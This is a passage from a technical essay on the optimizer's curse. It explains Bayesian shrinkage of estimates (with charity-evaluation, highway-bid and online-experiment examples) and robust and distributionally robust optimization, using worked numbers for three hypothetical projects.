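Suppose the errors for A and B have a correlation of 0.9, perhaps because both estimates use the same market forecast. With a prior mean of 5, the posterior means fall from 6.0 and 7.4 to about 5.7 and 6.9, because a shared error is now a likely reason that both estimates were above 5.

Correlated true values make the options more alike, which widens the gap under plain optimization, but they also let the estimate for one option inform another. GiveWell's estimates of how much mosquitoes' resistance to insecticide reduces the benefit of bed nets are an example. According to Adam Salisbury, a researcher there, GiveWell averaged noisy test results separately for each country and got reductions of 59% in Chad and 14% in neighboring Nigeria. Resistance in one country is evidence about resistance next door, so both figures should have moved toward a regional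 average. Using the unadjusted figures may have steered money away from Chad.

### A test on highway contracts

Vilkkumaa and Liesiö also tested shrinkage on 5,610 highway projects that California's transportation department put out to tender between 2000 and 2014. The department normally hires the lowest bidder, so a bid serves as an estimate of cost, and an overrun is a gap between modeled and realized value. The winning bids totaled $24.88 billion, and the final payments were $27.65 billion, or $2.77 billion more.

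The researchers used the 131 projects with only one bidder, where no selection took place, to infer that bids were generally 2.7% too low. Raising every bid by that amount would have left a gap of $2.10 billion. Using posterior means reduced the gap to $0.25 billion, but that figure is optimistic because the priors for individual projects came from data that included the final costs. The researchers therefore tried a prior that the department could have used at the time, centered on its own engineers' cost estimates. This left a gap of $0.63 billion, less than a quarter of the original.

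Shrinkage would have made the department's budget more accurate, but it wouldn't have made the roads cheaper. The model gives all bids on a project the same prior and error variance, so shrinkage doesn't reorder them, and the department would have paid largely the same contractors the same amounts. The model also treats the bidders' errors as independent, which is doubtful when they all price the same list of materials.

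### The charity evaluators' dispute over priors

Unlike highway departments, which have thousands of comparable projects, charity evaluators often have none, and they have argued about shrinkage for more than a decade. In 2011, Karnofsky criticized ranking charities by rough calculations of expected value without allowing for how rough they were. He endorsed the normal formula in principle but doubted that anyone could apply it to charities. It was unclear whether the prior for a deworming charity should be the average deworming charity, the average health charity or the average charity of any kind, and nobody had figures for any of these. Karnofsky preferred an openly intuitive adjustment because he thought intuition draws on many such comparisons at once, while a formula leaves most of them out.

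In a comment on the essay, David Barry worked out how much the prior matters. He took an estimate of $100 per life saved for treating a parasitic disease and assumed it lay in the top 5% of the possible range. The typical comparable charity then saves a life for about $260 if the middle 95% of such charities differ by a factor of ten in cost-effectiveness, and for about $4,500 if they differ by a factor of 10,000.

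Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer’s Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019), by a former GiveWell analyst, rejects the Bayesian remedy for most charitable decisions. The remedy suits an organization with many past estimates and precise measurements of the outcomes. Most philanthropic programs have never had such measurements, and a novel cause has no track record. Assigning equal probabilities to the unknown possibilities does not help, because a probability distribution does not represent ignorance. The essay also rejects Karnofsky's intuition as a substitute. If people can draw a prior, they can do the calculation. Otherwise they are using ordinary good judgment and should not call it Bayesian. The essay recommends looking for options that seem good under several unrelated models, and funding work whose results arrive soon enough to test the models.

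That advice is sound, but it doesn't justify using unadjusted estimates. Ranking by them gives the same result as using a prior with unlimited spread, which implies that a typical project could be worth almost anything, and hardly anyone believes that. Unaided judgment has a weakness too. As another commenter on Karnofsky's essay pointed out, charities may differ in value by several orders of magnitude, and intuition is often insensitive to differences on that scale.

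The decision maker may not need a precise prior. With a prior standard deviation of 2, the firm should choose B whenever the prior mean is below 7.3. With a prior mean of 5, it should choose B unless the standard deviation exceeds 4.6. Executives who disagree about the prior may therefore still agree on the choice. For a project unlike any before it, reasonable priors will probably lead to different choices, and a small trial may then be more useful than further argument about the prior.

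Salisbury describes GiveWell's later compromise, in which staff use judgment to shrink the inputs to their models but leave the final figure alone. One trial found that deworming children raised their adult income by 10%. No other study has replicated that result, and it looks too large given the small effects on schooling, so GiveWell multiplies it by 0.13. For a malaria drug with consistent results across good trials, it uses the published effect almost unchanged. Salisbury argues that people have better intuitions about the effect of deworming on income than about the cost-effectiveness of a whole program. If the inputs are independent, the product of their posterior means is the posterior mean of their product, but a cost that the model divides by needs separate treatment.

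Noah Haber, who won a prize in a contest for criticism of GiveWell's methods, proposed ranking programs by a pessimistic figure instead, such as the 20th percentile of each program's possible cost-effectiveness. Salisbury replies that this would penalize uncertain programs twice, because GiveWell has already shrunk the inputs. The second penalty changes the ranking of the three projects. The 20th percentiles around the unadjusted estimates are 6.6 for A, 7.2 for B and 5.6 for C, which puts the projects in the same order as their posterior means. The 20th percentiles of the posterior distributions are 4.5, 6.6 and 5.5, which puts A last. But Salisbury concedes that GiveWell can't tell whether its adjustments, such as the 87% cut for deworming, are too large or too small, since it almost never observes the true effects.

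### Wrong priors and extreme values

*Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) points out that the zero-gap result fails when the analyst's prior differs from the true distribution. An analyst who knows little will usually choose a prior that is too wide, and part of the gap then remains. For $n$ options with equal errors and a correct prior mean, the average gap is

$$(w-w^*)\,a_n\sqrt{s_*^2+e^2},$$

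where $s_*$ is the true spread, $w^*$ is the weight it implies, $w$ is the weight the analyst uses and $a_n$ is the average highest value among $n$ standard normal draws. Take ten options with a true spread of 1 and a standard error of 1. Without any correction, the average gap is 1.09. A prior twice as wide as it should be reduces it to 0.65. A prior half as wide as it should be overshoots, and the chosen option turns out better than its posterior mean by 0.65 on average. The choice is the same in all these cases, so a moderately wrong prior does limited harm when the errors are equal. It is more dangerous when they are unequal, as the firm's switch from B to A showed.

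The shape of the prior matters most for extreme estimates. Karnofsky's essay applies the normal formula to "Pascal's mugging", a thought experiment in which a stranger threatens enormous harm unless the victim hands over a few dollars. Suppose the prior has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the estimated value of complying is $X$ with a standard error that is also $X$. The posterior mean is then $X/(X^2+1)$, which falls as $X$ rises above 1, so beyond that point a bigger threat deserves less attention.

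This conclusion depends on the normal prior, which makes very large true values almost impossible. If the prior is a Cauchy distribution of scale 1, which has much heavier tails, the posterior mean levels off near 0.95 as $X$ grows. With even heavier tails, it increases without limit. The philosopher Toby Ord objected in a comment on the essay that neither a normal nor a log-normal prior is right for such cases. He added that even ordinary health programs don't quite fit a log-normal distribution, because some do harm and others save more money than they cost. If a few options are far better than the rest, a normal prior shrinks the best ones too much.

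Mudd and colleagues, who work at Meta, designed their hybrid method partly for this problem. In their model, the prior variance for experiment $i$ is $\lambda_i\tau$. The factor $\tau$ is common to all the experiments, while $\lambda_i$ belongs to one experiment and has an inverse-gamma distribution. An estimate far from the prior mean suggests a large $\lambda_i$, which raises the weight

$$w_i=\frac{\lambda_i\tau}{\lambda_i\tau+e_i^2}$$

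and so reduces the shrinkage for that experiment. Averaging over $\lambda_i$ turns the normal prior into a Student's t distribution, which has heavier tails. To keep the calculation fast enough for a large company's experiments, the method sets each $\lambda_i$ to its most probable value instead of simulating the whole posterior.

In simulations, the researchers tried a wrong prior mean, heavy-tailed effects, and launch decisions that also depended on a second outcome missing from the model. The hybrid beat the unadjusted estimates throughout. Ordinary shrinkage, with $\lambda_i=1$ for every experiment, did best when the prior was correct. They then compared the methods on 167 real experiments that the company had repeated:

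| Method | Mean absolute error (× 1,000) | Share of 90% intervals that held the target |
|---|---|---|
| Unadjusted estimate | 1.280 | 92% |
| Ordinary shrinkage | 1.121 | 91% |
| Hybrid shrinkage | 1.012 | 91% |

The hybrid's error was 21% lower than that of the unadjusted estimates and 10% lower than that of ordinary shrinkage. But the unadjusted intervals were already reliable, so selection had probably not distorted these experiments much. The results are good evidence that the method improves accuracy, but weaker evidence that it corrects a severe case of the curse.

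### When the error model is wrong

Shrinkage also relies on accurate standard errors. If the firm's analysts had reported a standard error of 1 for project A when the true figure was 4, A's weight would have been 0.8 and its posterior mean 9.0. The firm would have funded A and received 6.0 on average. A team that understates its uncertainty is therefore more likely to be funded than a more candid team with a similar project.

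Shrinkage works less well when the model is misspecified. In the dosing example, the standard error is zero, so the weight on the estimate is 1, and shrinkage leaves the modeled value of the worthless top dose at 99.5. Shrinking a model's coefficients instead of the values of the options can even create a gap, as ridge regression did in the example of the two cities.

An analyst can allow for such errors by adding an extra variance term to each $e_i^2$. Past decisions are the best guide to its size, if the organization has recorded their predicted and actual results.

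## Optimizing for the worst case in an uncertainty set

Shrinkage needs a prior, and the people making a decision may not agree on one. *Robust optimization* asks for less. The decision maker specifies an *uncertainty set*, the set of parameter values against which the decision should be protected, and chooses the decision whose lowest value over that set is highest. Write $d$ for the decision, $u$ for the uncertain parameters, $v(d,u)$ for the value and $U$ for the set. The problem is then

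$$\max_d\; L(d),\qquad L(d)=\min_{u\in U} v(d,u).$$

The *certificate* is $L$ for the chosen decision, a lower bound on realized value that the method reports along with its choice.

### Why selection does not spoil the certificate

If the true parameters $u^*$ lie in $U$, then $v(d,u^*)\ge L(d)$ for every decision $d$, including the chosen one, no matter how it was selected. According to Kurtz and van Parys (2026) in *Globalized Adversarial Regret Optimization*, robust optimization relies on this implication to avoid the optimizer's curse. An unbiased estimate lacks this guarantee because it is right on average only for an option named in advance.

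The certificate can fail only when the set does not contain the true values. Suppose the firm protects itself against each project being worth up to $k$ standard errors less than its estimate. With independent normal errors and $k=1$, each project's lower limit has an 84% chance of holding, but the chance that all three hold is only 60%. For all the limits to hold with 95% probability, $k$ must be 1.64 for one project, 2.12 for three and 3.28 for a hundred. Having more projects therefore requires a wider set, which lowers the certificate.

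An uncertainty set built from standard errors alone does not protect against model misspecification. In the dosing example, the certificate would be as inflated as the modeled value.

### The three projects at different levels of caution

If the uncertainty set for each project runs from its estimate down to $k$ standard errors below it, the lowest values of A, B and C are $10-4k$, $8-k$ and $6-0.5k$. The firm chooses A when $k$ is below 2/3, B when it is between 2/3 and 4, and C when it is above 4.

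| $k$ | Lowest value of A | Lowest value of B | Lowest value of C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 8 | 6 | A |
| 0.5 | 8 | 7.5 | 5.75 | A |
| 1 | 6 | 7 | 5.5 | B |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 5 | B |
| 5 | −10 | 3 | 3.5 | C |

Suppose again that A is really worth 7 and B 8. At $k=1$ the firm picks B, budgets for 7 and gets 8, so it avoids the regret of plain optimization. Haber's proposal to rank charities by their 20th percentile is the same rule with $k$ at about 0.84, if the errors are normally distributed.

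At $k=5$ the firm is too cautious. It rejects B because B might be worth 3, although a normal error that large occurs less than once in three million cases. Under the earlier prior, with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2, the firm gives up about 1.5 on average by choosing C over B. Even $k=1$ is too cautious if the prior mean is 9, because the firm then gives up 1.0 on average by choosing B over A. The robust rule does not use such information unless the decision maker builds it into the set.

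A short argument shows where the regret comes from. Let $c$ be the robust choice and $b$ the truly best project, and suppose every true value lies within $k$ standard errors of its estimate, above or below. Then

$$v_b-v_c\;\le\; v_b-L(c)\;\le\; v_b-L(b)\;\le\; 2k\,e_b .$$

The limit on regret depends on how noisy the estimate of the best project is. At $k=1$, the firm can lose at most 2 if B is the best, but up to 8 if A is. A robust rule works well when the firm knows a good option's value precisely, but it can miss a great option with little data behind it.

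### Boxes, ellipsoids and budgets

The shape of the set matters mainly when a decision combines several uncertain quantities, because the value of funding a single project depends on only one uncertain number. Suppose the firm can divide its money among the projects in shares $x_A$, $x_B$ and $x_C$, for a total value of $\sum_i v_i x_i$.

In a *box* uncertainty set, each parameter has its own range, and all parameters can be at the bottom of their ranges at the same time. The worst-case value is therefore the modeled value minus $k\sum_i e_i x_i$.

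An *ellipsoid* limits the combined size of the errors. With independent errors, it contains all values for which $\sum_i (v_i-V_i)^2/e_i^2\le k^2$, so a larger error in one project means the others can have only smaller errors. The penalty is $k$ times the standard error of the whole decision's value. It equals $k\sqrt{\sum_i e_i^2x_i^2}$ when the errors are independent, or $k\sqrt{x^\top E x}$ when they have covariance matrix $E$.

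A *budgeted set* starts from the box but limits how many parameters can take their worst values at once. Each value is $V_i-k e_i z_i$, with $z_i$ between 0 and 1 and $\sum_i z_i\le\Gamma$. If the budget $\Gamma$ is a whole number, the penalty is the sum of the $\Gamma$ largest terms $k e_i x_i$. Setting $\Gamma$ to zero gives the unprotected problem, and setting it to the number of parameters gives the box (Fairbrother, Goerigk and Zeng, 2026, *Constructing Data-Driven Budgeted Uncertainty Sets for Robust Optimization*).

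| Set, with $k=1$ | Best division of the money | Certificate | Chance that the set protects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box | All in B | 7.0 | 60% |
| Ellipsoid | 19% in A, 81% in B | 7.27 | 55% |
| Budgeted, $\Gamma=1$ | 20% in A, 80% in B | 7.6 | 49% |

The last column gives the probability, assuming independent normal errors, that some point in the set has every value at or below the true one. The ellipsoid and the budgeted set allow some money in A because these sets exclude cases where A and B both fall far short of their estimates. Their certificates are higher, but at $k=1$ these sets are also smaller and protect less often.

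The differences between the sets grow with the number of parameters. For a hundred equally uncertain projects with equal shares, the box subtracts $k$ standard errors of a single project, while the ellipsoid and a budgeted set with $\Gamma=10$ each subtract a tenth as much. If every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.5, the correct ellipsoidal penalty is about seven times larger than for independent errors. Goldberg, Poss and Shtern (2025), in *Smooth Uncertainty Sets*, note that the classical probability guarantees for ellipsoidal and budgeted sets assume independence. They propose a set that also limits how much related parameters, such as delays on adjacent roads, can differ. In their experiments, it performed about as well as an ellipsoid, and the resulting problems took much less time to solve.

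$k$ also depends on the assumed distribution of the errors. For an ellipsoid to contain three true values with 95% probability, $k$ must be 2.8 if the errors are normal. If the firm knows only the errors' covariances, the multivariate Chebyshev inequality that Goldberg and colleagues use requires a $k$ of 7.7.

### Turning the worst case into a linear program

A problem with a minimum inside a maximum isn't in a form that ordinary solvers accept. Linear programming duality removes the inner problem. Take the budgeted set with $k=1$ and suppose the firm has settled on its shares. An imaginary opponent then picks $z$ to make the loss as large as possible:

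$$\max_z\; 4x_Az_A+x_Bz_B+0.5x_Cz_C\quad\text{subject to}\quad z_A+z_B+z_C\le\Gamma,\;\; 0\le z_i\le 1 .$$

Attach a price $p\ge0$ to the budget and a price $q_i\ge0$ to each limit $z_i\le1$. Write $\ell_i$ for the possible loss on project $i$, so that $\ell_A=4x_A$, $\ell_B=x_B$ and $\ell_C=0.5x_C$. If $p+q_i\ge\ell_i$ for every project, then

$$\sum_i \ell_i z_i\;\le\;\sum_i (p+q_i)z_i\;\le\;\Gamma p+\sum_i q_i .$$

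Any prices that satisfy the condition therefore give an upper limit on the loss. Strong duality guarantees that the lowest such limit equals the worst loss exactly. The firm wants the penalty to be low anyway, so it can choose the prices and the shares together:

$$\begin{aligned}\max_{x,p,q}\;\;&10x_A+8x_B+6x_C-\Gamma p-q_A-q_B-q_C\\ \text{subject to}\;\;&p+q_A\ge4x_A,\quad p+q_B\ge x_B,\quad p+q_C\ge0.5x_C,\\ &x_A+x_B+x_C=1,\quad x,p,q\ge0 .\end{aligned}$$

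This is an ordinary linear program. For $\Gamma=1$ the solution is $x_A=0.2$ and $x_B=0.8$, with $p=0.8$ and every $q_i=0$. The possible losses on A and B are then both 0.8, so the opponent does equally well attacking either one. The certificate is $2+6.4-0.8=7.6$.

The survey *Theory and Applications of Robust Optimization* (2010) explains that the same steps work for any set with flat sides. An ellipsoid leaves a square root in the objective, which needs a somewhat more general solver. Budgeted sets have a further advantage for problems with yes-or-no decisions, such as finding a route. Fairbrother and colleagues note that if the original problem has a fast algorithm, so does the budgeted version. They also note that protecting against a list of past scenarios makes all nontrivial problems of this kind NP-hard, meaning that no fast general algorithm is known.

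They also note that after more than twenty years there was no principled way to build a budgeted set from data. Their method fits one around a list of observed cost scenarios and bounds how far the resulting decision can be from the best one for that list. In their example, the decision's worst-case cost is at most 1.56 times the lowest achievable. A later section covers sets sized from held-out data.

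### The price of robustness

Dimitris Bertsimas and Melvyn Sim developed the budgeted set in *The Price of Robustness* (2004), partly because the box, which Allen Soyster had proposed in 1973, gave up so much value. They proved that a limited budget can still give strong protection. Suppose a constraint contains $n$ uncertain coefficients whose errors are independent, symmetric and confined to known ranges. A decision protected with budget $\Gamma$ then violates the constraint with a probability of at most $e^{-\Gamma^2/(2n)}$. A sharper bound is approximately

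$$1-\Phi\!\left(\frac{\Gamma-1}{\sqrt n}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The budget needed for a given reliability therefore grows only with the square root of $n$, because independent errors largely cancel.

Their experiment was a knapsack problem, in which the decision maker picks the most valuable collection of items that fits within a limited capacity. There were 200 items, with estimated weights between 20 and 29, and the capacity was 4,000. Each true weight could differ from its estimate by up to 10%. The item values were certain, so any reduction in the total value is a real loss.

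| Budget $\Gamma$ | Total value | Value given up | Bound on the chance of exceeding capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5,592 | 0 | About one half |
| 2.8 | 5,585 | 0.13% | 45% |
| 14.1 | 5,557 | 0.63% | 18% |
| 25.5 | 5,531 | 1.09% | 4.2% |
| 36.8 | 5,506 | 1.54% | 0.57% |
| 59.4 | 5,456 | 2.43% | 0.002% |
| 200 (box) | 5,283 | 5.5% | 0 |

Giving up 1.5% of the value reduces the chance of an overload from about one half to at most 0.57%. Removing the remaining risk requires giving up another 4%.

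This favorable tradeoff depends on many independent errors of similar size. With only three uncertain coefficients, a budget of 2 bounds the probability of violating the constraint at 31%, which is little protection. If the scale that weighed all 200 items reads 5% too low, all the errors have the same sign and the bound does not apply.

### What robustness costs on real data

*Robust Procurement Planning for Community Choice Aggregators* (Jaradat, Himelic and Patankar, 2026) measured the price of robustness for a California public power buyer planning its purchases from 2025 to 2040. The buyer can build solar plants, wind farms and batteries, buy power on the wholesale market and sell its surplus there. The uncertain parameters are the hourly market prices, and their ranges come from six scenarios that the buyer produced by perturbing its own forecast.

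When the budget covered 28% of the prices, the certificate was lower than the unprotected plan's modeled value by about 14% of the plan's total cost. Full protection raised the difference to only about 15%. The unprotected plan relied on selling surplus solar power at forecast prices. The robust plans built less solar, sold much less power, and still met the same clean-energy and emissions requirements.

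The 14% and the knapsack's 1.5% measure different things. Much of the electricity plan's 14% may be an allowance for bad prices that the buyer will never have to spend. Jaradat and colleagues also fixed the plants and batteries chosen under one budget and varied the price assumptions. The portfolio chosen with a budget of 8% cost little more at forecast prices than the unprotected one and was modestly less sensitive to bad prices. Portfolios chosen with budgets of 20% and 40% were less sensitive still, but cost more at forecast prices. These budgets can't be read as probabilities, because a market that turns out cheaper than forecast will probably be cheaper in most hours.

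Robustness can also raise average performance, because errors in the estimates influence the decision more without it. *Sparsity Regularized and Robust Mean Variance Portfolio Selection Under Ellipsoidal Uncertainty* (2026) tested this on daily American stock returns from July 2004 to June 2026. At each of 215 dates, the researchers estimated returns from the previous 252 trading days, chose portfolios with and without an ellipsoidal uncertainty set around the expected returns, and recorded their performance over the next 21 trading days. In all four settings reported, the robust version had the higher average return and the higher Sharpe ratio, which divides the average return above the risk-free rate by its standard deviation. The largest improvement in the Sharpe ratio was from 0.32 to 0.47, and the smallest was from 0.4308 to 0.4312.

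These results are encouraging but fairly weak. The unprotected portfolios held little more than one asset on average, while the robust ones held three or four, so ordinary diversification might have produced much of the gain. Both kinds of portfolio also aimed for a return barely above the risk-free rate.

The shape of the set seems to affect when protection helps. *Deep Declarative Risk Budgeting Portfolios* (2025) summarizes a 2024 comparison of portfolio methods by Georgantas and colleagues. Portfolios built with a box did worse than the standard method in stable periods and better in stock market crises. Those built with an ellipsoid did better on five of six measures over the whole period, but not in crises. One would expect this if returns tend to fall together in a crisis, as the box assumes. In road traffic, Chassein, Dokka and Goerigk (2018), in *Algorithms and Uncertainty Sets for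 Data-Driven Robust Shortest Path Problems*, compared several kinds of set on measurements from Chicago and chose to focus on ellipsoids based on the results.

### Worst cases rarely coincide

Critics of robust optimization object that it plans for coincidences that almost never happen. If the errors in the firm's three estimates are independent and normal, the chance that all three projects are worth at least one standard error less than estimated is 0.4%. Budgeted and ellipsoidal sets partly address this objection by excluding such combinations. But the decision maker must still choose the set's size, and the certificate is little help in choosing it.

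Kurtz and van Parys demonstrated the difficulty with simulated normal data. The task was to meet a requirement at the lowest total cost when 50 unit costs were uncertain. They began with an ellipsoid containing 99% of the training data and shrank it. The best trade-offs between average and worst-case performance came from ellipsoids with roughly a third of the original radius or less, which contained no training points. They conclude that the guarantees for such sets are practically useless, since the guarantees apply only when the outcome falls inside the set.

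That conclusion is too harsh for normal data. An outcome with 50 components is nearly always far from the average in some direction, but a decision's value depends on only one combination of those components. An ellipsoid with a third of the original radius still subtracts about three standard deviations from that value. For a decision fixed in advance, the certificate would then hold in about 99.9% of cases, even though the set contains almost none of the outcomes. The certificate is always valid when the set contains the true outcome, but it is often valid when the set doesn't. The 99.9% figure is not reliable if the data are heavy-tailed or the covariance matrix is badly estimated.

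Another reply is to change the criterion. *Minimax regret*, which the statistician Leonard Savage proposed in 1951, chooses the decision whose largest regret over the set is smallest. A disaster that would hit every option equally then doesn't affect the choice. But the criterion can bring back the optimizer's curse. Suppose each project may be worth up to one standard error more or less than its estimate. A's largest regret is 3, which occurs if A is worth 6 and B is worth 9. B's largest regret is 7, which occurs if A is worth 14 and B is worth 7. The noise in A's estimate adds as much to B's largest regret as to A's, so it doesn't count against A. The firm therefore picks A, and would keep picking it until $k$ reached 12.

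If the firm assumes that estimates can only be too high, minimax regret switches to B once $k$ exceeds 4/3. Its choice therefore depends on the upper ends of the ranges, which don't affect the max-min rule. In an example from Kurtz and van Parys, the minimax-regret location for a service hub does worse than the uncorrected one both at the forecast and in the worst case. Minimax regret is also computationally intractable for many problems, even when the original problem is a simple linear program.

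Their alternative considers a range of set sizes. For each size, it calculates how far a decision's lowest value falls below the best certificate any decision could achieve at that size. It then chooses the decision whose largest shortfall across the range is smallest. For $k$ between 0 and 4, A falls short by up to 10, B by up to 2 and C by up to 4, so the firm picks B. It would still pick B if the range ended anywhere between 4/3 and 12, whereas the ordinary robust rule picks B only for $k$ between 2/3 and 4. In the experiment with normal data, most versions of the method gave better trade-offs than the robust and regret methods.

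## Protecting against distributions close in divergence

The uncertainty sets for the three projects bound each project's average value. That average summarizes many possible outcomes and their probabilities, which are also estimates. Some decisions depend on more than an average. A retailer's profit depends on how often demand exceeds the order and how far it falls short on other days, so two demand distributions with the same mean can have different optimal orders. An error anywhere in the estimated distribution can mislead the retailer, and sample average optimization favors orders whose profit such errors overstate.

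*Distributionally robust optimization* replaces the single estimated distribution with an *ambiguity set* $\mathcal P$, the set of probability distributions against which the decision maker wants protection. It chooses the decision with the highest worst-case average:

$$\max_d\; L(d),\qquad L(d)=\min_{Q\in\mathcal P}\; E_Q[v(d,\xi)].$$

As with uncertainty sets, if $\mathcal P$ contains the true distribution, the certificate $L(d)$ holds for every decision, including the chosen one.

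*Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) traces the idea to Herbert Scarf, who in 1958 studied a retailer that knew only the mean and variance of demand. An ambiguity set defined by a mean and a variance includes distributions that look nothing like the data, no matter how much data there is. More recent methods therefore include only the distributions within a chosen distance, the *radius*, of the observed one. Using a radius of zero is the same as sample average optimization.

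Kuhn and colleagues also connect the approach to the Ellsberg paradox, in which many people would rather bet on an urn with 50 red and 50 blue balls than on one with an unknown mix, even though the unknown mix may offer equal or better odds. The optimizer's curse is a better reason for caution, because a common preference is not necessarily a wise one.

### Relative entropy and its relatives

Suppose the estimate of 8 for project B is the average of 32 pilot results, of which 8 were worth 0, 16 were worth 8 and 8 were worth 16. The standard deviation of the results is 5.66, which gives the standard error of 1 used so far. The observed distribution is $P=(0.25,\,0.5,\,0.25)$. Now consider an alternative, $Q=(0.3,\,0.5,\,0.2)$, under which B is worth only 7.2. The *relative entropy* of $Q$ with respect to $P$, also known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is

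$$\sum_i q_i\ln\frac{q_i}{p_i}=0.3\ln\frac{0.3}{0.25}+0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.5}+0.2\ln\frac{0.2}{0.25}\approx 0.0101 .$$

It is zero only when the two distributions are the same. It is not symmetric, and swapping $P$ and $Q$ gives 0.0102.

Relative entropy belongs to a family called *φ-divergences*. Each member comes from a convex function $\phi$ with $\phi(1)=0$, applied to the ratio of the two probabilities:

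$$D_\phi(Q,P)=\sum_i p_i\,\phi\!\left(\frac{q_i}{p_i}\right).$$

| Divergence | $\phi(s)$ | Value in the example | Can an unobserved outcome have positive probability? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative entropy | $s\ln s-s+1$ | 0.0101 | No |
| Relative entropy, swapped | $-\ln s+s-1$ | 0.0102 | Yes |
| Pearson χ² | $(s-1)^2$ | 0.0200 | No |
| Total variation | $\tfrac12\lvert s-1\rvert$ | 0.05 | Yes |

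*Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics* (2024) describes the worst case as an adversary who reweights the observed samples within a budget. When the budget is measured by relative entropy, the worst-case weights are proportional to $p_i e^{-v_i/\gamma}$, where a smaller $\gamma$ shifts more weight to bad outcomes. At a radius of $0.5/32$, the weights on B's three outcomes become 31.6%, 49.2% and 19.1%, and the certificate is 7.00.

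A computer does not need to search over distributions to find this. For a relative entropy radius of $r$, the certificate equals

$$\max_{\gamma>0}\left\{-\gamma\ln\sum_i p_i e^{-v_i/\gamma}-\gamma r\right\},$$

so protection adds only one variable to the original problem.

### Why a small radius acts like a variance penalty

B's certificate is almost exactly one standard error below its estimate. To see why, write the alternative distribution as $q_i=p_i(1+t_i)$, where $\sum_i p_it_i=0$ so that the probabilities still add up to one. Let $m$ and $\sigma^2$ be the mean and variance of the value under $P$. Then

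$$E_Q[v]=m+\sum_i p_i t_i(v_i-m).$$

If $\phi$ is smooth with $\phi'(1)=0$, its Taylor expansion around 1 gives

$$D_\phi(Q,P)\approx\frac{\phi''(1)}{2}\sum_i p_i t_i^2 .$$

Suppose first that the adversary may choose any $Q$ but pays a price $\lambda$ per unit of divergence. The adversary then minimizes

$$\sum_i p_i\left[t_i(v_i-m)+\frac{\lambda\phi''(1)}{2}t_i^2\right].$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $t_i=-(v_i-m)/(\lambda\phi''(1))$, and substituting this back gives a worst case of about

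$$m-\frac{\sigma^2}{2\lambda\,\phi''(1)} .$$

A divergence penalty therefore acts like subtracting a multiple of the variance.

An ambiguity set gives the adversary a fixed budget $r$ instead of a price. The size of the changes is then limited by $\sum_i p_it_i^2\le 2r/\phi''(1)$, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives a worst case of about

$$m-\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2r}{\phi''(1)}} .$$

For relative entropy, $\phi''(1)=1$. If the estimate is a mean of $n$ outcomes and the radius is $\rho/n$, the amount subtracted is $\sqrt{2\rho}\,\sigma/\sqrt n$, or $\sqrt{2\rho}$ standard errors.

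If the estimates for A and C are also means of $n$ outcomes, the certificates are about $10-4\sqrt{2\rho}$ for A, $8-\sqrt{2\rho}$ for B and $6-0.5\sqrt{2\rho}$ for C. The firm chooses A when $\rho$ is below about 0.22, B when it is between 0.22 and 8, and C when it is above 8. At these two thresholds $\sqrt{2\rho}$ equals 2/3 and 4, the same numbers of standard errors at which the choice changed with the earlier ranges. The approximation is close for B, whose exact certificate at $\rho=8$ is 4.09 instead of 4.

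For the three projects, then, the ambiguity set is another way of subtracting standard errors. It does more when the decision affects the spread of the value. The retailer buys at 2, sells at 5 and faces exponentially distributed demand with a mean of 100. If 50 days of data matched that distribution and the retailer set $\rho=0.5$, the best order would fall from about 92 units to 78. Average daily profit would fall from 117 to 115, but the standard error of the 50-day average would fall from 23 to 19, so the certificate would rise by about 2.

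If the retailer subtracts the standard error directly, the resulting problem is generally nonconvex and therefore hard to solve reliably. The divergence version remains convex whenever the original problem is, as Duchi, Glynn and Namkoong (2016) explain in *Statistics of Robust Optimization*. When the adversary can only reweight observed outcomes, the certificate also can't fall below the worst one.

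The penalty takes a different form for total variation, because its $\phi$ has a kink at 1. *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Gotoh, Kim and Lim, 2026) shows that the penalty is then proportional to the difference between the highest and lowest possible values. In the pilot example, a radius of 0.05 lets the adversary move 5% of the probability from the outcome worth 16 to the one worth 0, which lowers the mean by 0.8. A firm that suspects some of its records are wrong may prefer this protection, but a single extreme value can dominate the penalty.

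Duchi and colleagues also show how to set the radius for a given reliability. On the scale used here, $\rho=1.35$ subtracts 1.64 standard errors, and the chance that the certificate lies below the value of the best available decision approaches 95% as the data accumulate. This result assumes a single best decision, and near ties weaken it in practice. If the three projects had the same value and their independent estimates were equally noisy, the highest certificate would lie below that value only about 86% of the time.

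### The least conservative certificate

Any method can avoid disappointing its user by reporting a very low value, so a useful comparison must also reward high reported values. Van Parys, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2017) formalize this trade-off in *From Data to Decisions*. They define *out-of-sample disappointment* as the probability that the chosen decision's realized value is lower than the value the method reported. Sample average optimization does badly by this measure. For a decision fixed in advance, the probability of disappointment stays near one half however much data there is, and for the best-looking of three equally valuable projects, it is 7/8 if the errors are independent and symmetric.

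Van Parys and colleagues consider every method that turns the observed frequencies into value estimates and a decision, subject to mild continuity conditions. They require the probability of disappointment to shrink at least as fast as $e^{-rn}$, to leading order in the exponent, for every true distribution. Among the methods that meet this requirement, they look for the one that gives the highest estimated value.

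Such a problem usually has no single winner, because one method may report more on some datasets and less on others. Here there is one. It chooses the decision with the highest

$$L_r(d)=\min_{Q}\left\{E_Q[v(d,\xi)]\;:\;\sum_i \hat p_i\ln\frac{\hat p_i}{q_i}\le r\right\},$$

where $\hat p_i$ is the observed frequency of outcome $i$. On every possible dataset, its reported value is at least as high as that of any other method that meets the requirement. The observed distribution comes first in the relative entropy, whereas most earlier work put it second.

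The proof uses Sanov's theorem from large deviations theory, by which data with frequencies $\hat P$ occur under a true distribution $Q$ with probability roughly $e^{-n\,D(\hat P,Q)}$, where $D$ is relative entropy. This is why the data are the first argument of $D$. The robust method can disappoint only if the true distribution lies outside the set, meaning $D(\hat P,Q)>r$, and the probability of such data shrinks at the required rate.

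Suppose another method reports a higher value on some dataset. Then some distribution $Q$ strictly inside the set around that dataset gives the decision a lower value than the method reported. If $Q$ is the true distribution, the probability of similar datasets shrinks more slowly than $e^{-rn}$. The method disappoints on all of them, so it breaks the requirement.

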